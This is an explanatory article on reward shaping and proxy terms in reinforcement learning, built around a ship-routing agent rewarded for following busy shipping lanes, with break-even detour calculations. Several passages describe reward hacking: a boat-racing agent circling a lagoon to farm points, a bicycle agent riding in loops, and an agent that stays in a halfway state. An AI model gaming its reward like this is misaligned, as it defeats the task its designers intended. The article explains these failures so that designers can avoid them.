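# Proxy terms in reward shaping: how a bonus for well-travelled routes can lead a learned agent away from better ones

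## Rewards, shaping terms and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After the agent takes an action, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used the method to play backgammon, to control robots and, more recently, to train large language models after their first round of learning from text. Nobody gives the agent worked examples of the right action, so the designer has to convey the goal through the reward.

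Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide an agent, and these often stand for rules of thumb. For instance, a ship-routing agent from 2025 earns a small bonus for following lanes that other ships have used. Such rules hold most of the time, but when they fail, the bonus can lead a trained agent away from a better route.

### A ship on a grid

In this example, a ship starts in the bottom-left corner of a four-by-four sea chart, and a port is in the top-right corner. At each step the ship moves one square north, south, east or west. If a move would take it off the chart, it stays where it is.

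The *state* is the agent's situation, which here is the square the ship occupies. On a real ship it would also have to include weather, fuel and nearby vessels. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each move, for example 10 for the move that enters the port and 0 for every other. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start to the port. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. On this chart, it gives a move for each of the fifteen squares outside the port.

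The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With γ = 0.9, the shortest crossing has a return of 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.90, because the reward of 10 arrives on the sixth and last move. A crossing of eight moves has a return of 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.78. With γ = 1, both returns would be 10, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter crossing.

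An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return. The return is "expected" because the same action can have different results; for example, a current might push the ship sideways one time in ten. Together, the states, actions, rewards, chances of moving from one state to another and discount factor make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the best choice depends only on the current state, however the ship got there.

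### Why a reward on arrival is hard to learn from

A new agent knows nothing about the port. Until it first arrives, every move earns 0, whether towards the port or away from it, so the agent can only wander. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, 20 reach the port, so an agent moving at random has about one chance in 205 of making the shortest crossing. On average it needs about 59 moves to get there. On a chart of twenty by twenty squares, the average rises to about 3,100 moves, although the shortest route takes only 38.

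Even after the agent reaches port and gets its one reward, it has to work out which moves on its long, looping route helped. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes this "temporal credit assignment problem" as perhaps the biggest challenge in the field. One of his examples is backgammon with a reward of one for winning and zero otherwise. A good early move earns nothing until the game ends, and by then many other moves and dice rolls have also affected the result. As the delay grows, the number of positions that might matter can grow exponentially, and so can the number of games the agent needs. Laud measures the difficulty by what he calls the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. For the ship, which is rewarded only in port, that is about the length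 of the crossing.

Rewarding only the final goal is a bigger problem for robots than for ships on grids. *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (2022) deals with a simulated arm that has to stack three boxes by setting nine continuous controls. If the only reward comes when the stack is complete, the arm needs a lot of guidance to complete it even once, and random movement provides little.

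Researchers call a reward like this *sparse*, because most steps earn nothing, and *delayed*, because it comes long after the actions that earned it. Its advantage is that it rewards what the designer wanted, which was for the ship to be in port.

### Adding a shaping term

The usual remedy is to keep the task reward, R, and add a second reward, the *shaping term* F. After each move the agent receives R + F. Both R and F can depend on the state the agent left, the action it took and the state it reached.

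For the ship, let F be 0.1 for every move that brings it closer to the port and −0.1 for every move that takes it further away. A ship that sails east from its corner now learns immediately that the move was reasonable, whereas before it had to reach the port by luck to find out. Over a six-move crossing, the extra rewards add 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁵), or about 0.47, to the return. This amount is the same for all twenty of the shortest routes, so they still tie.

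Laud describes the result as learning in "a more supportive environment". The learning algorithm is unchanged, but the problem it faces provides better feedback. The designer usually supplies the knowledge in F, but an agent can also learn it. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) had an agent practise on a series of easier tasks and learn a predictor of intermediate rewards from them. The agent then used the predictor on harder tasks, with no hand-written term.

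Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent trains on R + F while its performance is evaluated on R alone. The agent cannot distinguish the two terms because it receives only their sum at each step, so a tenth of a point for heading the right way counts as much as a tenth of a point for arriving.

Definitions of shaping vary a little. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on training several agents at once, includes cases where the designer drops R and trains on F alone. Bahrpeyma uses the word only for adding F to R, and calls training on F alone reward replacement. The narrower usage is more helpful because it keeps R as a standard for judging the effect of F.

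The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943 the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by rewarding it by hand for closer and closer approximations to the full act. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces the first printed use of the word to Skinner's 1951 article on how to teach animals. The article explains how to get a dog to hold its head high by rewarding it whenever its head rises above a line on the wall, then raising the line. Roboticists adopted the idea in the 1990s. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot Shaping*, used reinforcement learning to "shape" simulated and real robots towards a chosen behaviour. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) applied Skinner's successive approximations to a mobile robot, and the 1998 book *Robot Shaping* proposed a discipline of "behavior engineering".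 By 2017, when Wiewiora's encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* appeared, the term meant supplemental rewards for making progress towards a solution. Unlike Skinner's trainer, who stops rewarding the low head once the dog can hold it higher, a fixed shaping term keeps rewarding the same moves until training ends.

### Two reasons for adding a term

Designers add shaping terms for two quite different reasons, and confusing them causes much of the trouble with such terms.

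One reason to add F is to speed up learning. The designer is happy with R and wants the agent to reach the policy that is best under R sooner. The 0.1 for approaching the port serves this purpose. In Laud's account, shaping works when the new problem is easier to learn and the old problem's optimal policy is still optimal.

The other reason is that the designer wants something R leaves out. Suppose some squares on the chart are busy shipping lanes, and F is now 0.1 for every move into a busy square. The twenty shortest routes no longer tie, because those with more busy squares earn more, and the agent will learn to prefer them. With a large enough bonus, a longer route through the lanes will beat a short one across empty water. The term works as intended if the designer wants ships in the lanes, but if it was only meant to help the ship find the port, this is a fault, and the designer may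 well not notice it because the ship still arrives.

A term meant to speed up learning and a term meant to express a preference are both added to the reward as R + F, so the formula doesn't show which was intended. Descriptions of the technique don't always make this clear either. *ARMS* gives speeding up learning as the main goal of reward shaping and adds that it "may change the learned policy". That change is a risk when the term is meant only for speed, but it is the purpose of a preference term. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) also describes shaping in general as a way to save time, with extra rewards supplying prior knowledge so that the agent spends less time on random exploration. Yet the ethics shaping in its title has a different purpose, and an ethics term would have to change the best policy to achieve it, unless the task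 reward already favoured ethical conduct.

The two kinds of term call for opposite tests. To check a speed term, a designer can train one agent with it and one without, give both enough time, and compare the routes they settle on. Any loss on R is a mark against the term. A preference term should make the routes differ, and a score on R alone can't show whether it has succeeded, because no policy beats the optimal one on R. Once learning has run its course, the best a preference term can do on that score is break even. (Early in training the picture is muddier, since a preference term may happen to speed up learning as well.)

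The size of the term also means something different in each case. The coefficient on a preference term sets how many extra hours at sea a busy lane is worth, whether or not anyone thought of it that way. A speed term involves no such trade-off, and the designer can let it fade out once the agent has found its way, whereas fading out a preference term removes the preference.

In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of the shaping term F, now known as potential-based shaping, that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This makes it well suited to speeding up learning but useless for expressing a preference that the reward R lacks.

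A shaping term usually goes wrong when the designer adds it to speed up learning and it also changes which behaviour the agent prefers. *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* repeats a warning from earlier work that a careless shaping term can mislead the agent towards a policy that is only locally optimal, centred on something the designer accidentally made attractive.

A bonus for well-travelled routes could naturally serve either of two purposes. The designer may be using old tracks as a hint about where good routes lie, in which case the bonus should help the agent search without changing which route is best. Or the designer may want the ship to sail where others sail, in which case the best route should change. A designer who hasn't decided between these purposes can't tell whether a longer voyage through the shipping lanes is a bug.

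### Proxies

Even a designer who wants ships in the lanes probably cares about safe water rather than traffic itself, and uses traffic because a computer can count it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that earns reward because it usually goes along with what the designer wants.

Like a shaping term, the task reward may be a proxy. A ship that docks with a ruined cargo receives the same reward of 10 as any other ship that docks. Bahrpeyma's example is the reward model in language-model training, a second model that learns from people's comparisons between answers and then gives each new answer a single score. Training rewards a high score as a proxy for the good answer people wanted.

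The standard caution about proxies is *Goodhart's law*, usually quoted in a later paraphrase as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The same might apply at sea, where the lanes are busy because captains chose them for their own reasons, without a bonus for doing so.

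*Reward hacking* is the corresponding failure in a trained agent, which gains proxy reward in ways that lower its performance on the task itself. In a crude case that any observer would spot, a ship shuttles between two busy squares to collect the bonus and never docks. A ship that reaches port two hours late because the lanes earned it more reward is harder to judge. Its behaviour looks like ordinary caution, and it is ordinary caution if the designer had good reason to want the ship in the lanes.

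## A ship-routing agent rewarded for following busy lanes

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada, built a ship-routing agent that earns a bonus for following other ships. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation* (2025), they trained it to cross the Gulf of St. Lawrence, the wide estuary between the Atlantic and the ports of Quebec and Ontario. Most earlier routing agents learned a single voyage each, but this one receives its start and destination as part of its input, so one policy can serve several voyages.

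At each step the agent chooses a neighbouring cell on a map and one of five speeds between 8 and 22 knots. It observes its position, its speed, the wind direction and the coordinates of its start and destination. It doesn't observe traffic, so it learns where the busy lanes are only by sailing through them in training and collecting the bonus. If the lanes later moved, it would keep to the old ones until someone retrained it.

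### From ship tracks to a traffic graph

The traffic data come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system through which ships report who and where they are. An international rule from 2000 requires all ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages to carry it, according to *AIS transponders*, a summary by the UN's shipping agency, the IMO.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues started with more than 10 million satellite records of ships in the Gulf between 2013 and 2024. A ship's records can be from a minute to more than an hour apart, so the researchers drew straight lines between the recorded positions and read off a position for every minute. At 14 knots a ship covers about 26 kilometres in an hour, or roughly four cells of their map, so some of the moves in the data are guesses.

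The map is a grid of 8,687 hexagons, each covering about 36 square kilometres. Hexagons suit routing because all six neighbours of a cell are about the same distance away, whereas a square's diagonal neighbours are further away than those that share a side with it. A ship's track becomes a list of cells on this grid.

From these lists the researchers made a traffic graph, a network whose nodes are the cells and whose edges join neighbouring cells. To train the agent, they used all the 2024 records of cargo ships and tankers. Each edge stores a weight for how common the move is and the average speed of the ships that made it. The edges have no direction, so sailing a lane eastwards counts the same as sailing westwards.

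### The reward formula

After each move the agent receives the sum of six terms.

| Term | Formula | Value for one move |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 2δ | 2, 0 or −2 |
| Frequency | clip(log(1 + edge weight)/5, 0, 0.5) | between 0 and 0.5 |
| Wind | −1 if the wind is above 10 metres per second, otherwise 0 | −1 or 0 |
| Fuel | −0.001 × fuel use | about −0.03 at 8 knots, −0.53 at 22 knots |
| Time | −0.001 × travel time | depends on the unit of time |
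| Step | −1 | −1 |

In the progress term, δ is the number of cells the move takes off the shortest path to the destination along the traffic graph. A move towards the port therefore adds 2 to the reward, and a move away subtracts 2. The term looks like potential-based shaping but lacks the discount factor, which is 0.99 here. In the frequency term, "clip" turns any value below 0 into 0 and any value above 0.5 into 0.5.

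Fuel use is 0.05 × speed³ × drag, plus 0.02 × wind speed, where drag ranges from 1 to 2 depending on the angle between the ship's heading and the wind. The values in the table assume a drag of 1 and a speed in knots, the unit in which the agent chooses it. The size of the time term is less clear because its formula doesn't include a unit. Crossing one cell at 14 knots takes about a quarter of an hour, so the time penalty is close to zero if time is measured in hours and about 0.9 if it is measured in seconds.

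The agent gets no separate reward for reaching port, but once it arrives it no longer receives the penalty for each step. If it never arrives, the episode ends after five times as many moves as the shortest path needs. Finally, the researchers divide the sum of the six terms by the length of the voyage's shortest path and multiply it by a fixed reference length, to make long and short voyages comparable. This scales every term by the same factor, so the trade-offs between them don't change.

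The frequency term is the route-frequency bonus. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues include it for safety, arguing that a cell many ships have crossed is probably safe to enter. They concede that the bonus "can be suboptimal, as less-visited states may yield better solutions", but they call it a soft preference that does not dominate the reward.

The formula supports them on one kind of failure, in which a ship circles among busy cells instead of heading for port. The bonus is at most half the step penalty, so a ship that makes no net progress loses roughly 0.5 or more with every move and gains nothing by staying at sea. But when two routes both reach port, the bonus can offset the penalty for a few extra moves. Its size determines the break-even detour, the extra length at which a busier route and a shorter quiet one earn the same return.

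It is less clear which of shaping's two purposes the bonus is meant to serve. If it expresses a preference for safe water, it would be part of what the designers want from the ship. But in their evaluation they describe the agent's true objective as keeping the penalties low, which would make both positive terms only aids to learning. Their abstract also lists "route diversity" among the things the reward balances, although none of the six terms rewards variety.

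Their simulator, MariNav, can't show whether the busy cells are safer. Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) compare it with other simulators in *JAXNAVISIM* and note that it handles a single vessel and has no collision check. A busy lane in MariNav contains no other ships, so the agent gets the bonus for traffic with no risk of collision.

### Two readings of "edge weight"

How large the bonus is depends on what "edge weight" means, and the published description leaves room for doubt.

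In the text, the weight is a transition probability. Of all the ships that leave cell A, some share goes next to cell B, and of all those that leave B, some share goes next to A. The weight of the edge between A and B is the average of these two shares. Spadon, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Maritime Transportation Behavior Using AIS Trajectories and Markovian Processes*, whose method the agent's designers follow, define the edge weight in the same way and treat the number of transits as a separate quantity. A probability can't exceed 1, so on this reading the bonus never exceeds log(2)/5, or about 0.139. (This takes "log" as the natural logarithm, since the researchers write log₁₀ elsewhere when they want base ten.)

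Other details fit a count of transits better. If the weight were at most 1, the cap of 0.5 could never take effect, so there would be no reason to include it. The safety argument is also about numbers of ships. Taking log(1 + x) is a common way to compress counts that range from a few to several thousand. The designers also list both the probability and the count in their table of symbols. It is normal to store counts on such a graph, too. The one in *Data-Driven Trajectory Imputation for Vessel Mobility Analysis* (2026), also based on AIS data and hexagons, includes the number of records and the number of distinct ships in each cell.

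If the weight is a count, a single transit gives a bonus of 0.139, the most that a probability could give. Eleven transits give 0.497, and from the twelfth the bonus is capped at 0.5. Since the graph covers a year, a lane that averages one ship a month earns the same bonus as the busiest lane. The bonus would then distinguish water that ships almost never use from water they use regularly, but not a minor lane from the main channel.

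The probability measures how usual a move is among ships already in the cell, and the usual move from a quiet cell may be one that hardly any ship makes. In a lane with no branches, the weight is 0.5 regardless of the amount of traffic. If equal numbers of ships sail each way, half of those leaving any cell go forward and half go back, so the average of the two shares is 0.5. If all the ships sail the same way, the shares are 1 and 0, and the average is still 0.5. The table below applies the formula to invented traffic.

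| Edge | Transits a year | Bonus if the weight is a probability | Bonus if it is a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet lane without branches | 2 | 0.081 | 0.220 |
| Main lane without branches | 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.5 |
| Busy open water, ships leaving evenly in all six directions | 300 | 0.031 | 0.5 |

When the bonus uses probabilities, the agent earns as much per move on a lane that two ships used in a year as on the main lane, and more than twice as much as in crowded water where ships fan out. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that many ships make a cell safe.

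Where a lane forks, though, the probability favours the busier branch. Members of the group had met a related problem in earlier work on forecasting ships' paths. Spadon, Kumar and colleagues (2023) warned in *Multi-Path Long-Term Vessel Trajectories Forecasting with Probabilistic Feature Fusion for Problem Shifting* that conditional probabilities alone would bias their model towards routes with more traffic, and added information about the ship's course and its distance from the route.

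MariNav's code is public, so reading it should show whether the program computes the bonus from counts or probabilities. The largest possible bonus is 3.6 times as big with counts, so the answer matters for any claim that the preference is soft.

### Moves the agent cannot make

Past traffic also restricts the agent in a way that no reward can outweigh. The agent's *action mask*, which sets the probability of forbidden moves to zero, permits only moves along the edges of the traffic graph. The agent therefore can't take a route that leaves the graph, however good that route might be.

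How much of the sea this closes to the agent depends on which edges the graph has. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues describe a single edge between any two adjacent cells, which could mean that all neighbouring water cells have one. But each edge also stores an average observed speed, which requires that at least one ship has made the move. Spadon and colleagues measure path lengths on a graph that has an edge only where the transition probability is above zero. They found recorded moves in about 17% of the Gulf's cells in 2020 and 20% in 2022, counting ships of every type. If the agent's graph follows the same rule and traffic in 2024 was similar, the agent cannot enter around four-fifths of the Gulf.

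The mask has two more rules. One forbids the agent to return immediately to the cell it has just left, which stops it from shuttling between cells and has nothing to do with traffic. The other applies at the start of a voyage if the first cell has six neighbours. It removes the neighbour with the lowest edge weight, which the designers call the "least promising neighbor". That neighbour is the least usual first move, but a designer would still need to find out whether it is the least promising.

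The graph also affects the progress term, because distance to port is measured along its edges. If no cargo ship took the direct route across a bay in 2024, the graph has no edges there. The "shortest path" then follows the lanes around, and the agent earns 2 points per move for taking it. So even without the frequency term in training, the agent's route would still depend heavily on past traffic.

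A later study from the group shows that the mask can instead leave nearly all the water open. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) modelled Arctic shipping with a mask that removes moves only at coasts and at the few pentagons that a hexagonal grid of the globe has to include. Their graph has 39,053 edges among 14,206 cells, about 92% of what an unbroken sheet of hexagons would have. They also inferred the reward from recorded voyages, whereas the 2025 agent's designers wrote theirs by hand.

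### What the training runs showed

The training voyages followed three tracks across the Gulf, each in both directions, with winds from random days in August 2024. The researchers trained the variants for ten million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each policy update to keep training stable. They used three random seeds and reported the average return over the last 100 episodes.

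PPO with the action mask did best, with an average return of 68.03. Adding the eight most recent observations to the agent's input gave 60.94, and adding a recurrent network, which has its own memory, gave −40.47. Without the mask, every variant ended between about −1,474 and −1,707. The unmasked agents kept making invalid moves, which end the episode with a 1,900-point penalty.

A masked variant with a curiosity bonus, which is also a shaping term, averaged −6.97. One neural network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network, and the agent gets a larger bonus where the prediction is poor, usually in states it has seldom visited. The designers suspect that the bonus interfered with the rest of the reward. Their evidence is thin, since the standard deviation across the three seeds was 100.92. At least one run must have gone badly, and another may have gone about as well as plain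 masked PPO.

The most direct evidence about the busy lanes comes from an ablation, a run with part of the design removed. With the mask but no positive rewards, the agent scored −1,295.14 and made little progress. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues concluded that the agent needs the shaping rewards from the traffic graph, and kept those rewards in all the other runs.

That conclusion applies to two terms combined, because the ablation removed progress and frequency together. Progress probably accounts for most of the effect. It gives a reward of 2 for every move towards the port, while the frequency bonus gives at most 0.5. Because the edges have no direction, the frequency bonus is also the same for a ship sailing the lane the wrong way, so an agent that has never found the port learns little from it about where to go. The experiment lacks a run with progress but without frequency, which would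 show how much the bonus for busy lanes helps or hurts.

The returns of 68.03 and −1,295.14 are also hard to compare, because an agent that receives only penalties can't score above zero. The designers write that they removed the penalty terms before comparing the two agents, but a return of −1,295.14 makes little sense without penalties. They may have meant that they removed the positive terms. They also plot separate learning curves using only the penalties, which is a fairer comparison. But every agent had either both positive terms or neither, so even these curves don't isolate the effect of either term.

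In a last comparison, the researchers compared the trained agent with four other ways of choosing a route: real voyages from the AIS records, a greedy rule that always makes the move that most reduces the distance to port, Dijkstra's algorithm, and A*. The last two are standard methods for finding the path with the lowest total weight through a graph. The agent had the highest average return and the real voyages had the lowest.

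The comparison scored each method on the agent's own training reward, including the frequency bonus. The agent had trained for ten million steps to maximise that reward, while Dijkstra's algorithm and A* minimised travel time plus a penalty for unreliable edges. The graph methods also used the average speed of past ships on each edge, whereas the agent chose its own speed. Under the fuel formula, slowing from 18 knots to 8 saves about 0.27 per move, nearly twice the largest frequency bonus that a probability could give. Unless the time penalty is large, the agent could have scored higher through its choice of speed alone, without finding a better route. The designers recommend that future work measure fuel consumption, lateness and similarity to real routes directly.

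They attribute the poor results of the real voyages to aims that the reward leaves out, such as regulations, operating constraints and the needs of particular cargoes, rather than to bad decisions by the crews. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for the frequency bonus, because the busy lanes are made up of voyages like these. If the captains chose those lanes for reasons that the reward leaves out, a ship with a different cargo or schedule may have no reason to follow them.

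## How a small bonus per step changes which route is best

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues give their ship agent a bonus for using busy lanes, which they call a soft preference. The agent maximises its return over a whole voyage and can collect the bonus at every step of a busy route, so the total can matter even though each bonus looks small beside the penalty of 1 per step. To judge how soft the preference is, a designer needs to know the break-even detour, which is the number of extra steps at which the bonuses offset the added penalties. They don't report it, so the break-even figures below are calculated from their reward formula and aren't results of their experiments.

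### Two routes to the same port

Suppose a quiet, direct route to port takes L steps and a route through busy lanes takes k more. Every step carries a penalty c, and only the busy route earns a bonus, f per step. For now, let the discount factor be 1, so that late rewards count as much as early ones.

Both routes begin L cells from port and end there, so the ship agent's progress rewards add up to 2L on either route, however much a ship wanders in between. They make no difference to the comparison, which leaves:

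- quiet route: −cL
- busy route: −(c − f)(L + k)

The busy route has the higher return when (c − f)(L + k) is less than cL. Multiplying out and cancelling gives (c − f)k < fL, or

k/L < f/(c − f), as long as f is smaller than c.

The right-hand side is the break-even detour as a fraction of the direct route. Equivalently, the busy route scores higher if its bonuses, f(L + k), exceed the penalty for its extra steps, ck. With c = 1 and f = 0.5, the bonuses from two busy steps offset the penalty for one extra step. The extra steps also earn the bonus, which offsets part of their own penalty.

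| Bonus per busy step (c = 1) | Break-even detour | Longest busy route that beats a quiet one of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 101 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 105 |
| 0.139 | 16% | 116 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 133 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 199 |
| 0.9 | 900% | 999 |

The rows for 0.139 and 0.5 show the ship agent's largest possible bonus if "edge weight" means a probability or a count of transits, respectively. Neighbouring cells on its map are about 6.5 kilometres apart, so a 100-step voyage is roughly 650 kilometres long. A bonus of 0.139 can add about 100 kilometres to that voyage, and a bonus of 0.5 can nearly double its length.

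These are upper limits, because a quiet route usually earns some bonus too. If it earns g per step, the break-even detour shrinks to (f − g)/(c − f). On the count reading, a lane that two ships used in a year earns 0.220 per step and the main lane earns 0.5, so the agent will accept a route up to 56% longer to use the main lane. On the probability reading, all lanes without branches earn the same bonus, so the agent has no reason to take a longer route to use a busier lane.

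The cost of a step matters as much as the bonus. In strong wind, the ship agent's wind penalty doubles the step cost c, which cuts the break-even detour for a bonus of 0.5 from 100% to 33%. A time penalty measured in seconds would have a similar effect. The agent will therefore accept longer detours through busy lanes in calm weather than in strong wind, although the safety argument for the bonus gives no reason for this difference.

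### When a bonus only breaks ties

A designer might want the agent to take the busier of two equally short routes but never to sail further for it. The shortest detour adds one step, so the total bonus on a route of L + 1 steps must be less than the penalty for one step, which means f(L + 1) < c, or f < c/(L + 1). On a 100-step route with c = 1, the bonus must stay below about 0.01 per step. The ship agent's largest bonus is about 14 times that limit on the probability reading and 50 times on the count reading.

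The threshold also depends on the length of the voyage, falling from about 0.048 for 20 steps to 0.002 for 500. A bonus of 0.04 would only break ties on a 20-step voyage, but on a 100-step voyage it would outweigh four extra steps. This is awkward for an agent that uses one policy for many voyages. The agent's designers rescale the reward by voyage length, but this doesn't change the threshold.

Raising the bonus gradually lengthens the best route in sudden jumps. If the only busy route is 120 steps long and the quiet one is 100, the two tie at a bonus of 20/120, or about 0.167. At 0.16, the best policy takes the quiet route, so the bonus adds no steps. At 0.17, it takes the busy route, which is 20 steps longer. A designer who tried 0.16 on this map might reasonably conclude that the bonus was harmless, and then find that a slightly larger one, or the same one on another map, changed the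 route.

*IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) gives a minimal example of the same jump. An agent chooses once between two actions. The first earns a task reward of 1, and the second earns 0 but matches the designer's preferences exactly. The first action also incurs a penalty of β × log 4 for departing from those preferences, where β is the penalty's weight. When β rises past 1/log 4, or about 0.72, the best choice switches from the first action to the second, and the agent's task reward drops from 1 to 0.

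Some terms are meant to change which route is best, so a coefficient small enough only to break ties would defeat their purpose. For example, when an agent has to avoid obstacles and the penalty begins at an obstacle's surface, the best policy passes with almost no room to spare. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) therefore adds a cost that moves the penalty boundary outwards. The paper states that this changes the optimal policy "by construction", and calls the term reward augmentation to distinguish it from shaping that preserves the optimum. With a term like this, the designer should choose the break-even detour, since it sets how much further the agent will travel for more clearance.

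### Loops and detours

An agent can also collect a bonus by going round in circles. The ship agent's progress rewards cancel out over a loop, so a loop of m busy steps earns m(f − c). For the ship agent, f is always smaller than c, so every lap loses reward.

Keeping the bonus below the step cost does little to prevent long detours. With a bonus of 0.9, every lap would still lose reward, but the agent could prefer a route almost ten times as long as the direct one. As the bonus f approaches the step cost c, the break-even detour grows without limit, and once f exceeds c, the agent can gain reward by circling forever.

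The best-known failures of this sort are loops. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set an agent the tasks of balancing on a simulated bicycle and then riding it to a goal. Randløv (1998) described the balancing task in a popular article in Danish, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* At each moment the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and could shift its weight to lean into a turn. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

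Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded their bicycle-riding agent for moving towards the goal and did not penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. Far from the goal, a circle 40 metres across brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer on one half of each lap and takes it about 40 metres back on the other. Only the first half was rewarded, so the agent gained reward on every lap. An equal penalty for moving away, like the one in the ship agent's progress term, would have cancelled that gain. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell traced well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that aren't potential-based.

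The agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled widely there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players did. The proxy here was the game's own score rather than an added shaping term. Each repeated hit brought a net gain, so the agent was rewarded for staying in the lagoon.

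Both agents circled because going round earned them more reward than it lost them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small mistaken reward can be enough to cause this kind of failure. In its example, an agent earns a large reward M at a goal but has to pass through a halfway state where its reward is −1. After each visit to the goal, it spends a long time back in an ordinary state where its reward is 0. If the designer mistakenly gives the halfway state a reward of M/20 because being there usually leads to the goal, the best policy can change. When M is 100 and a round trip takes 1,000 steps, repeated trips earn the agent about 0.1 per step, while staying in the halfway state earns it 5 per step. The best policy under the mistaken reward therefore never leaves the halfway state. Under the true reward, that policy earns −1 per step,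 the worst possible result.

According to Marklund and colleagues, this is likely when the agent can't return often to states with high reward but can return often to states that are useful only for reaching them. A ship routing task meets both conditions, since the voyage ends at the port but the ship can pass through the same busy cells many times. The step penalty is then an important safeguard, which a designer would remove by raising the bonus above it.

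Another way to prevent loops is to give each bonus only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards generated by language models, warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer routes or delay the end of an episode. A one-time bonus can't build up through repetition, but it can still change which path the agent prefers. If the ship received a bonus only on its first visit to each cell, a second lap would earn no bonus. A detour through busy lanes never needs to enter a cell twice, so it would collect the same bonuses as before, and the break-even detour would not change.

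*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) deals with delay by comparing rewards per step. The robot rides in episodes of fixed length and earns a reward for standing still once it reaches the target zone. The maximum reward per step is higher for standing there than for riding, so the robot has no reason to delay its arrival. But this comparison doesn't settle every choice of route. If a longer trail earned the robot more reward per step than a shorter one, the difference over the whole ride could outweigh the reward lost by arriving later, by the same arithmetic as for the ship.

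### What discounting changes

The ship agent trains with γ = 0.99, so a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Later steps therefore reduce the return by less than earlier ones. With discounting, the progress rewards also no longer cancel out, because a detour can delay them.

The break-even detour therefore depends on where the extra steps fall. In the earlier example of a 100-step quiet route, with a bonus of 0.5 per step on the busy route and no discounting, the busy route can be up to 99 steps longer and still have the higher return. The figures for γ = 0.99 assume that the extra steps don't change the ship's distance from port.

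| Where the busy route's extra steps fall | Most extra steps with which it still wins |
|---|---|
| All at the start | 24 |
| Spread evenly | about 52 |
| All just before the last step into port | no limit |

On the quiet route, the agent nets 1 per step (2 for progress minus the penalty of 1), which adds up to 63.4 after discounting. If the agent makes its progress first on a busy route, it has already earned about 94.5 by the time it is one cell from port. It then loses 0.5 on each extra step, but discounting keeps the total loss below 18.5 however many there are, so the busy route still earns more overall. If the extra steps come first, they delay every progress reward, and the busy route loses its advantage after far fewer of them.

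With discounting, the cap on the bonus is not enough by itself to keep the agent from circling. An agent that circles in busy water for ever loses 0.5 per step, or at most 50 in total after discounting. A quiet voyage of 69 steps or more loses more than 50 in step penalties. Without other rewards, the agent would do better to circle for ever than to make such a voyage. The progress rewards prevent this, because they add 126.8 on the 100-step voyage and a circling ship gains none overall.

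*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* describes a related effect, in which γ = 0.99 weakens the incentive to arrive early when the robot is still far from its target, so it uses a separate exploration reward to guide the robot over long distances.

### How much task reward the agent can lose

The two-route example depends on a particular map, but the range of the shaping term limits the loss in task return on any map. If F always lies between a and b, the optimal policy for R + F has a task return at most (b − a)/(1 − γ) below that of the optimal policy for R.

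For the proof, write J_R(π) for the expected return that a policy π earns from the task reward alone, and J_F(π) for what it earns from the shaping term. Let π* be the best policy for R, and let π′ be the best policy for R + F. Since π′ is the best for the sum,

J_R(π′) + J_F(π′) ≥ J_R(π*) + J_F(π*).

Moving the task returns to one side gives

J_R(π*) − J_R(π′) ≤ J_F(π′) − J_F(π*).

The left-hand side is the loss of task return, and the right-hand side is the extra shaping reward that π′ collects. Any policy's total shaping reward is at most b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ) and at least a/(1 − γ), so the extra is at most (b − a)/(1 − γ), which completes the proof.

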